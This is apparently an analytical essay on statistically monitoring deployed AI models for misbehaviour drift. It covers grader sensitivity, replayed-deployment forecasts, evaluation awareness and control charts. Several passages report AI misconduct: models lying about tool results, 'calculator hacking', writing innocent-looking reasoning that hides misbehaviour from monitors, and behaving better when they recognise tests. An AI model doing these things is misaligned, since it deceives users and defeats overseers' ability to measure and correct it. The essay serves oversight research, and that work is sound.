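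The smallest shift the test had an 80% chance of detecting was about 3 points for Qwen on self-interest with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, on both self-interest and oversight, and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. When the test found no drift, Kaplan reported how large an undetected drift could still be, using the smallest range around zero that contained the 90% interval. This was 3 points for some comparisons but 9 for one, where finding no drift was only weak evidence that the model hadn't changed.

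Three percentage points is 3,000 per 100,000, which is far too coarse for the rates in a production specification. The method is better suited to pointed questions on which a model misbehaves fairly often. Those questions need to cover separate behaviors, each with its own score. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven behaviors did not change detectably, even though self-interest fell by about 18 points.

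Error bars also depend on what counts as an independent observation. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Replies to six wordings of one question are not independent, and in this study that dependence raised the variance of some comparisons as much as threefold. Kaplan therefore calculated error bars by resampling whole questions. A laboratory grading production traffic should resample whole conversations for the same reason.

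### Drift that reasoning hides

Switching off Qwen's reasoning produced the most surprising result. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
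| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the test with reasoning on detected no drift and put an upper limit of 3 points on any it had missed. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drift of 30 points. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of training, this version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The 42% is probably too low, because the grader flagged only 77% of answers known to be harmful. It flagged no correct answers as harmful, so the Rogan-Gladen correction raises the figure to about 55%.

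Readings of the model's internal activity agreed with the reasoning-off results. At 75% harmful content, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful version. But these readings are sensitive but not specific. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the answers on self-interest any worse.

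It is not clear why reasoning hides the drift, but a few sentences are enough to hide most of it. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift at 75% harmful from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to hide some of it too, though less. Qwen apparently was not planning harm in its reasoning and then giving a well-behaved answer, since less than 2% of replies fit that pattern. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may give its original safety training a chance to take effect.

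A laboratory should include the reasoning setting in the configuration it records with every turn. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a laboratory that qualifies a model only with reasoning on has not qualified it for those operators.

These results come from two small models in which the experimenter deliberately induced drift, and most doses had a single training run. Kaplan did not test closed models or ordinary provider updates, and the questions looked like tests, which a model might recognize. The reasoning-on results also compare versions that ran on different servers. The unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers, which is too little to explain a gap of 30 points. Whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models is still unknown.

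### When the grader changes

A laboratory will want to replace its grader as better models appear. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models as graders. The newer ones found more of the real problems, and their severity scores were closer to those of human experts. Sheahan concluded that o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for the job. But a better grader can make an unchanged model look worse. If the grader's sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, the number of confirmed violations rises by half.

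When a drug maker changes a test, the EMA guideline may require it to repeat part or all of the validation. A company that moves a test to another laboratory must revalidate it, compare results on representative samples, or justify doing neither. An AI laboratory can run the old and new graders side by side on, say, a million stored turns. People can then see how the change affects the count by reading only the turns on which the graders disagree. If the laboratory has kept the responses from past months, it can also regrade them with the new grader so that the whole chart uses one scale.

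Between replacements, the laboratory should keep the grader's exact version and instructions unchanged, and regularly run the grader on a stored set of responses with agreed labels. If the results change, the cause is probably the grader, since the responses are the same.

The grader may also need rechecking when only the monitored model has changed, because a new model might write longer or more heavily qualified answers that the old grader scores incorrectly. In 2015, the FDA encouraged companies to consider, based on risk, whether changes in the manufacturing process call for revalidating their tests, according to *FDA Guidance on analytical procedures and methods validation published*.

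### Graders weaker than the model

For this reason I am only partly convinced by Kaplan's argument that a grader need not be as capable as the model it judges. Kaplan reasons that detecting drift requires only a comparison, so the grader's errors cancel as long as they are the same before and after. It is true that a grader that consistently misses half of all violations will still report twice as many when the actual number doubles. But if the new model's violations are also subtler, and the grader now misses three-quarters of them, it will report the same number as before.

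*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the same problem in the statistical correction. Using one set of error rates for two models biases the comparison if the grader's accuracy differs between them. The Lee correction still works when the true violation rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates on violations and on acceptable responses stay the same. A more capable model could well break that condition. Kaplan also acknowledges that the grader cannot detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

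Human labels may not be good enough to check a grader against. Under the EMA guideline, when a company validates certain complex tests against a reference method, the reference should perform at least as well as the new test. Reviewers who cannot find a subtle security flaw in a model's code do not meet that standard. Planted flaws help because the person who planted them knows the right answer even if no reviewer could have found it. But they are an easier test than flaws that a stronger model might devise.

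Some graders compensate by reading the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, which can greatly increase sensitivity. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which 40% to 80% of one model's misaligned responses consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. But the gain depends on the reasoning staying informative. When Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training each time a monitor caught misbehavior in its reasoning, the model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent, which would appear on a control chart as an improvement.

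A laboratory can check whether a model's reasoning has become less revealing by grading a sample of turns twice, once with the reasoning and once without. If the extra violations found in the reasoning disappear after an update but violations in the answers continue at the same rate, the reasoning may have become less revealing, and the laboratory needs to measure the grader's sensitivity again.

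## Choosing what to sample: live traffic, replayed conversations and fixed questions

Even an accurate grader gives a misleading result if it grades the wrong turns, just as the Devonport testers were misled by checking the wrong bottles. To get turns to grade, an AI laboratory can sample production traffic, replay past conversations through a model to see how it would respond, or ask the model the same set of questions each time.

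| | Production traffic | Replayed conversations | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | What the released model is doing now | What a model would do with recent requests | How a model handles situations that somebody chose |
| Main cost | Grading, and finding harm only after it has happened | Building a realistic copy of the serving system, then generating and grading responses | Writing questions and replacing those that become too easy |
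| Privacy | Only traffic that users and customers let the laboratory read | The same, and the laboratory must also store the conversations | Few limits if the questions are invented |
| Can the model tell it is a test? | There is no test to recognize | Seldom in chat, more often in some coding tasks | Often, especially if the questions are invented |

Production traffic is the only source that shows what users received. Grading all of it is possible but expensive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all outside use of the model that involved tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If grading a turn cost one cent, grading all the turns in a day with 100 million would cost $1 million, while grading a sample of 100,000 would cost $1,000.

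Fixed questions make comparisons simpler because the requests stay the same. They also let the laboratory test dangerous situations that rarely arise. But the error rates depend on how the questions were chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results on prompts chosen to be difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI introduced these prompts because its models already did too well on the earlier set for it to show further progress.

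Replay tests a new model on real requests before release, so it can give a warning before anyone uses the model. The main question is how accurate that warning is.

### OpenAI's replay study

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of replay, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after that message and had a newer model write the next response. An automated audit searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. The researchers then froze the graders' instructions, measured how often each kind of violation occurred, and used that rate as the forecast. After release they ran the same graders on real traffic.

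The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of violation. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded the conversations, labeling only the final response in each.

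They compared replay with two simpler methods. The first used Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This set covered nine of the 20 kinds. The second method assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

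### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting whether a violation would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts got it right in 7 (54%). Replay was right in all five cases where only one method was right.

Three of those five cases concerned extremism. The violation rate in production rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 or more each time, but the fixed set could not show the change because no model had produced a violation on its extremism prompts. A test that every model passes cannot show a trend, though it may still be worth keeping as a safeguard.

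Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replay's advantage was also smaller when the researchers included minor changes, with 20 of 27 directions right against 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically give a forecast of about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare violation from a common one. But for GPT-5.4, replay did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). A method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

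Williams and colleagues say this is partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and replay added errors of its own. Replay was closer to the truth for only 3 of the 9 kinds of violation whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed more. For example, the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled, and the replay forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

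When rates change little, it is hard to estimate them more accurately than by assuming no change, but that assumption gives no warning when they do change. A laboratory could reasonably keep the last measured rate as its default estimate and use replayed conversations to look for large departures from it.

The forecasts' advantage over Challenging Prompts on actual rates is also less certain than it first appeared. The April forecasts initially beat the fixed prompts clearly (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected a mistake that had weakened the fixed-prompt estimates, and the p-value rose to 0.047. The team does not treat this corrected result as confirmatory. The original March forecasts, scored the same way, give a p-value of 0.13.

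### Changed prompts and imperfect simulation

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The previous model's rate was 11 cases per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but in production it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can go wrong because users send different requests after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real serving system. The researchers separated these causes with an extra replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment:

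- Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's production traffic shows the error from imperfect simulation, because the model and the mix of prompts are the same.
- Comparing it with GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's prompts shows the error from changed prompts, because the model and the simulation are the same.

The total error is the product of the two, and they can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low. Imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the simulation (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

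This is encouraging, because a laboratory can improve its simulation more easily than predict its users. But the prompts came from successive versions of one product, released only a few months apart. If the next model could send email, old conversations would contain few requests to do so. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that replay works after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that rates often varied more within one release than between releases, so it may help to replay only the most recent traffic.

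Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each can depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first the simulation fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

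By July 2026 OpenAI was using replay routinely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed the same kind of traffic through the old and new models and compared the two replays, which cancels simulation errors that affect both models equally. The median simulation error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against production, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It could have avoided this by keeping the old simulation running until it had checked the forecasts.

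### Why a model may behave better during a test

In a drug plant, only the people can behave better under observation. A tablet's composition is fixed before an inspector tests it, and a chemical reaction runs the same way whether or not anyone will sample the product. A manager, however, might put the best operators on a qualification batch, which is a good reason to insist on the usual staff.

The input to a model may reveal that the model is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of every 100,000 turns but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of the questions in a fixed set, the measured rate will be 1 per 100,000. Grading more answers would not correct this underestimate.

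Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is already affecting results. It can also increase during training, as in one run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, where it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

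| | Production | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row measures what the model can work out when asked, and the others measure what it wrote without being asked. The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely schoolwork or users trying out the model. Awareness was slightly lower in replay than in real use. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect it is being tested.

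The near-100% figures do not apply to every fixed set. The traditional evaluations in this comparison included public coding and mathematics benchmarks and invented scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. They did not include Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and may be much harder to recognize as tests. A laboratory could therefore reduce the problem by building its fixed set from real requests.

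Models may also recognize replay more easily as they improve. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra also received fewer flags for serious misalignment, 34 compared with Sol's 73. The reduction was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so evaluation awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain it. This check cannot rule out an effect from evaluation awareness that was missing from Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI had found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning contained.

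A fixed test showed a much larger difference between the models. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in some very difficult hacking exercises. Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The replay and the exercises measured different behaviors, so their results need not agree, but a laboratory that had seen only the exercise results might have concluded that the problem was solved. In independent tests of Astra, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

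One possible remedy is to alter the model during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests and could then suppress its evaluation awareness by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. It is less clear how well this would work on a model that had learned on its own to recognize tests.

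Production traffic avoids the problem because the laboratory can choose which turns to grade after the model has responded, so the choice cannot affect the response. A model might still behave well only because it suspects that someone monitors all its traffic, but the measured rate would be correct as long as the suspicion lasted.

### The traffic left out

A sample of real traffic represents only the users in it. For the main forecasts, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons.

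With these exclusions, a low violation rate would be weak evidence that the model follows either of the example clauses from the behavior specification. Businesses that write their own restrictions mostly use the API, so a sample without API traffic would contain few chances to break an operator's restriction. Documents with hidden instructions often arrive as attached files, which the sample would also leave out.

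People who refuse permission may also use the model differently from those who give it. Someone discussing an illness or a legal dispute has more reason to refuse, and a bad answer in these conversations could be especially harmful. A laboratory cannot estimate the difference by sampling more of the people who agreed.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers usually cannot see production traffic. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published.

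Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through recent OpenAI models and compared the results with production. The forecasts were better than one might expect from such old data. In the main study's version of this test, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when replaying recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly ranked two models by their rate of a given violation 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Individual forecasts could be much worse. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

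WildChat is least useful for checking agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of violation most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Outsiders also can't see most models' full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the error rose much more for concealed uncertainty.

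Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four laboratories by the share of their WildChat responses that GPT-5.4 judged misaligned. For the 11 models also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the order was almost the same. This might mean that WildChat picks up serious misalignment, but it might equally mean that common faults, such as making things up, largely determine both rankings. The judge was also an OpenAI model rating OpenAI's competitors. Replacing it with another judge hardly changed the order, but that judge came from OpenAI too.

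For now, outsiders can use public chats to check a laboratory's broad claims about ordinary conversation. To check claims about agents, they would need either newer public data that includes tool use or a laboratory willing to run the outsiders' graders on its private traffic.

### A sampling plan for an imagined assistant

OpenAI does not expect replay, at the scale it used, to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A laboratory can get more from a limited budget with stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare failures, with a correction for the resulting bias, but it also helps with more common ones.

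Suppose an assistant handles 10 million turns a day that the laboratory may read, and the laboratory can afford to grade 100,000 of them. From past data, it expects one kind of violation to occur at these rates:

| Kind of turn | Share of traffic | Expected violations per 100,000 | Turns in a simple random sample | Turns under the plan | Violations expected under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
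| Ordinary chat | 80% | 5 | 80,000 | 55,000 | 3 |
| Searching the web or reading files | 15% | 20 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Actions such as sending email or editing files | 4% | 200 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 36 |
| Anything that a cheap automatic filter marks as risky | 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 35 |

Each turn belongs to only one group, and the filter takes priority. The plan follows a standard rule for rare events, sampling each group in proportion to its share of traffic times the square root of its expected event rate.

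The graders should find about 78 violations in the 100,000 turns, but 78 per 100,000 is not the assistant's rate, because the sample contains too many risky turns. The laboratory has to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic:

overall rate = 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.04 × 200 + 0.01 × 500 = 20 per 100,000

The standard error of this estimate is about 3.2 per 100,000, compared with 4.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 190,000 turns to match that precision. The plan is also much better at detecting an increase in violations among actions. A simple random sample would contain about 8 violations from that group, so a doubling could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The plan's sample would contain 36, enough to make a doubling obvious within a day.

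If the expected rates are wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. Ordinary chat still needs a large sample, because the laboratory might be wrong to think it safe. If the rate there rose from 5 to 50, the graders would find about 28 violations instead of 3. The laboratory should also record the filter's version, since a new filter would move turns from one group to another. For long agent jobs, where violations tend to cluster, it could grade one random turn from each sampled job and weight the result by the job's length.

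Before changing the weights or the system prompt, the laboratory would replay 200,000 recent conversations through both the old and the new configuration. With simple random sampling, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 violations per 100,000 conversations. Smaller increases would often be detected only after release.

The laboratory would also run about 1,000 fixed questions every week and before each change. Some would cover dangerous requests that seldom occur, and others would come from real conversations, used with the users' consent. The laboratory would chart these results separately, because averaging them with production rates would describe neither. When it replaces old questions, it should run the old and new sets together for a while to see how much of any change in the results comes from the questions.

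The laboratory could offer business customers whose traffic it is not allowed to read a grader that runs inside their own systems and returns only counts. Some would refuse, and the laboratory should say that its rate does not cover them. The overall rate could be much higher than the measured one. If the unread traffic made up 30% of all turns and had a rate of 100 per 100,000, the overall rate would be 44 per 100,000, more than twice the 20 that the laboratory had measured on the rest.

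## Setting a baseline and reading control charts

Sampling and grading give the laboratory a misbehavior rate for each week. That rate will vary a little even if nothing has changed, so the laboratory must decide which changes to investigate. Drug makers use control charts to make this decision. In an example from Minitab's *Statistical Tools for Process Validation, Stage 3* (2017), a manufacturer measures the hardness of five tablets every hour and plots the results. If no point falls outside the chart's control limits, the operators don't adjust the press.

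A chart of misbehavior works on the same principle, but it tracks a proportion instead of a measurement, and usually a very small one.

### From baseline to control limits

*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) divides the work into phases. A company first decides what to measure and checks its instruments. It then collects a baseline, uses it to learn how much the process normally varies, and sets the control limits. After that, it plots each new point as it arrives and occasionally reconsiders the limits.

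Let p̄ be the share of graded turns in the baseline that were violations, and n the number of turns graded each week. If the turns are independent and the true rate is constant, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of

σ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

The chart's center line is p̄, and its control limits are p̄ ± 3σ. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives this formula for the p-chart, the standard control chart for proportions. The formula assumes a simple random sample, so for a stratified sample the laboratory would replace σ with the standard error of its weighted estimate.

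Williams and colleagues published production rates for 20 kinds of violation, so we can try the formula on real figures. GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 turns. Suppose a laboratory grades 100,000 random turns a week. For an event this rare, the standard deviation of the weekly count is almost exactly the square root of its average, here √17.8 = 4.2. The limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are therefore about 5.1 and 30.5. The weekly count would have to reach 31 to pass the upper limit and raise an alarm.

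If the true rate stays at 17.8, a count of 31 or more turns up about once in 350 weeks. A chart's average run length is the average number of points before an alarm, and it should be long while the process is unchanged and short once it has changed. Even with an average run length of 350 weeks, or nearly seven years, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 14%.

When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful content rose to 39.0. At that rate the weekly count crosses the old limit 92% of the time, so the laboratory would usually notice within a week if it kept the old limits on the chart after the release. If it had started a new baseline immediately, 39.0 would have become normal and the chart would have stayed flat.

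The table applies the same calculation to six of OpenAI's categories. It counts only alarms at the upper limit.

| Violation | GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 rate per 100,000 | Upper limit | Average weeks to detect the rise | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 316.8 | 1.6 | 550 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 89.2 | 1.0 | 520 |
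| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 78.4 | 31 | 460 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 39.0 | 30.5 | 1.1 | 350 |
| Violent content | 11.4 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 42 | 290 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 110 |

Fabricated facts and violent content both rose by 20%. The chart would show the rise in fabricated facts in less than two weeks, but the rise in violent content would take most of a year to appear, only because violent content is rarer. To detect both equally quickly, a laboratory has to grade far more turns for violent content or use a different chart.

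### How good the baseline has to be

These figures are correct only if the old rate is known exactly, and a laboratory has only an estimate. Ten baseline weeks would contain about 178 cases of hateful content on average, but could easily contain 165 by chance. The estimated weekly average would then be 16.5 and the upper limit 28.7, so false alarms would come about every 110 weeks instead of every 350. OpenAI's estimate of 17.8 is even less certain, with a standard error of about 3, because it comes from about 200,000 conversations with some 36 violations.

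*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about measurements. Limits based on an estimated standard deviation are too narrow at least half the time. The chapter recommends Gandy and Kvaløy's method, which widens the limits until there is a 90% probability that the average run length is at least as long as intended. In one example with 100 baseline measurements, this raises the standard deviation multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38. The chart then reacts slightly more slowly to real changes.

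The chapter gives 25 samples as the standard size for a baseline. At one sample a week, that would take longer than some models last. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1 cover only four weeks and end two days before its data for GPT-5.2 begin. Daily sampling would give 28 samples in four weeks, but with the same grading budget, each sample would contain only two or three cases of hateful content. The laboratory would do better to grade several times as many turns during the first month, as the FDA recommends for a newly qualified process, and then cut back.

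### When the expected count is below one

GPT-5.2 produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 turns. The formula gives control limits of −1.9 and 3.5 per 100,000. A rate can't be negative, so no point on the chart can fall below the lower limit to signal an improvement.

The upper limit is also unreliable. Three-sigma limits suit a symmetric bell curve, and weekly counts that average 0.8 are far from symmetric. Nearly half the weeks have no violations, and most of the rest have one or two. Counts of four or more exceed the limit and occur in 0.9% of weeks, so the chart gives a false alarm about every 110 weeks. If the counts followed a bell curve, it would give one about every 740 weeks.

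Zwetsloot and colleagues prefer limits based on probabilities for processes like this. The laboratory picks a tolerable false-alarm rate and finds the smallest count that would be reached by chance less often than that. Setting the alarm at five violations instead of four gives a false alarm about every 710 weeks. The chart would still catch the rise to 4.6 in about two weeks on average, but it would take about 42 weeks to catch a doubling to 1.6. For much rarer events, charting the time between them makes more sense than charting weekly counts.

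### Adding up small rises

The violent-content case fails for another reason. After the rate rises to 13.7, the count crosses the limit in only 2.4% of weeks. The average wait is 42 weeks, and one time in ten it is more than 96. (The published rise may itself be chance. The difference is 2.3 per 100,000 and its standard error is about 2.8. The rest of this example supposes that it was real.)

A p-chart is a Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart, who introduced control charts. It judges each week separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row count for no more than one. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a version for counts that Lucas developed in 1985. If D is this week's count, the new total is

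C = max(0, previous C + D − k)

and the chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot build up credit that later hides a bad one. The constant k lies between the acceptable average μₐ and the average μ_d that the laboratory wants to detect:

k = (μ_d − μₐ) / ln(μ_d/μₐ)

For violent content this is 2.3 / ln(13.7/11.4), or about 12.5. Weekly counts of 14, 11, 16 and 15 would move the total from 0 to 1.5, 0, 3.5 and then 6. While the true rate is 11.4, a typical week subtracts 1.1, so the total keeps returning to zero. The total climbs if the rate is 13.7, because a typical week then adds 1.2.

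With h set at 19, a standard approximation puts false alarms at about one every 300 weeks, close to the p-chart's rate, while the average time to detect the rise falls from 42 weeks to about 15. Some of OpenAI's models stayed current for less time than that, so a laboratory would also need to grade more turns to catch rises this small. If it graded a million turns a week, even the ordinary p-chart would detect the rise in about five weeks on average, provided that random sampling were the only source of variation.

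The chapter also describes a CUSUM at Motorola, where technicians pulled samples of 16 bonded wires until they broke and counted a particular kind of break. The acceptable average was 1.88 such breaks per sample. The CUSUM signaled an increase at the tenth sample and the conventional chart at the fourteenth, even though the designers had chosen the CUSUM to give fewer false alarms.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a simpler alternative. Each week's plotted value is

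z = λD + (1 − λ) × previous z

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, this week's count has a weight of 20%, last week's 16%, the week before that 12.8%, and so on. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the limits can be closer together. They are

μₐ ± A√(λμₐ/(2 − λ))

where A plays the part of the usual 3. For violent content with λ = 0.2 and A = 3, the upper limit is 14.8 instead of 21.5.

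The two methods perform almost equally well. When the average of normally distributed measurements rises by one standard deviation, the chapter gives average detection times of 44 points for a Shewhart chart and 10 for either a CUSUM or an EWMA with comparable false-alarm rates. For a rise of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 points compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM and 2.4 for the EWMA. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support running a Shewhart chart alongside one of the others. They also point out that a CUSUM is designed around the smallest change worth detecting quickly. The laboratory has to decide whether a 20% rise in violent content matters, for example, before it can choose k.

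After a repair, the laboratory can start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. In the chapter's main example, this cuts the average number of points needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.4, while the average number of points before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### Trend rules and what they cost

Many companies try to make a Shewhart chart more sensitive by adding trend rules, which raise an alarm on a pattern of points even if none is outside the limits. The best-known set comes from the Western Electric Company, whose handbook appeared in the 1950s. As Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* lists them, its four tests raise an alarm for:

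- one point more than 3σ from the center line
- two out of three consecutive points more than 2σ from it on the same side
- four out of five more than 1σ from it on the same side
- eight in a row on the same side.

In 1984 Lloyd Nelson published a set of eight tests. He lengthened the run on one side of the center line to nine points and added patterns such as six points steadily rising or falling and 14 points alternating up and down. Another test flags 15 consecutive points within 1σ of the center line, which is suspiciously little variation. At an AI laboratory, that might mean the software was grading the same stored responses every week.

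Each extra rule increases the chance of a false alarm. For example, any given eight points from a stable, symmetric process have a 1 in 128 chance of all falling on the same side of the average. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) shows how to calculate the rules' combined effect exactly. It treats the chart as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, where each state records how close each rule is to triggering an alarm. According to Analyse-it, a chart with only the 3σ rule gives a false alarm about every 370 points on average, compared with about every 92 points for a chart with all four Western Electric rules.

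On a weekly chart, the extra tests raise the rate of false alarms from one in seven years to one in less than two. That might be acceptable for a single chart, but a CUSUM detects small sustained shifts without the additional false alarms. Analyse-it recommends most of the extra tests only while a company is still bringing a process under control. An AI laboratory could likewise use them to look for unexplained patterns in the baseline, then rely on the 3σ limits and a CUSUM for routine monitoring.

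### Twenty charts at once

A laboratory that tracks 20 kinds of violation has 20 charts. If each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm in a given week and the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5.3% (1 − 0.9973^20), or about one every 19 weeks. Using all four Western Electric rules would raise the rate to one every four or five weeks. If the laboratory also drew separate charts for each of 50 large customers, it would have 1,000 more charts and two or three more false alarms a week from the 3σ limits alone, and staff would soon stop investigating alarms carefully.

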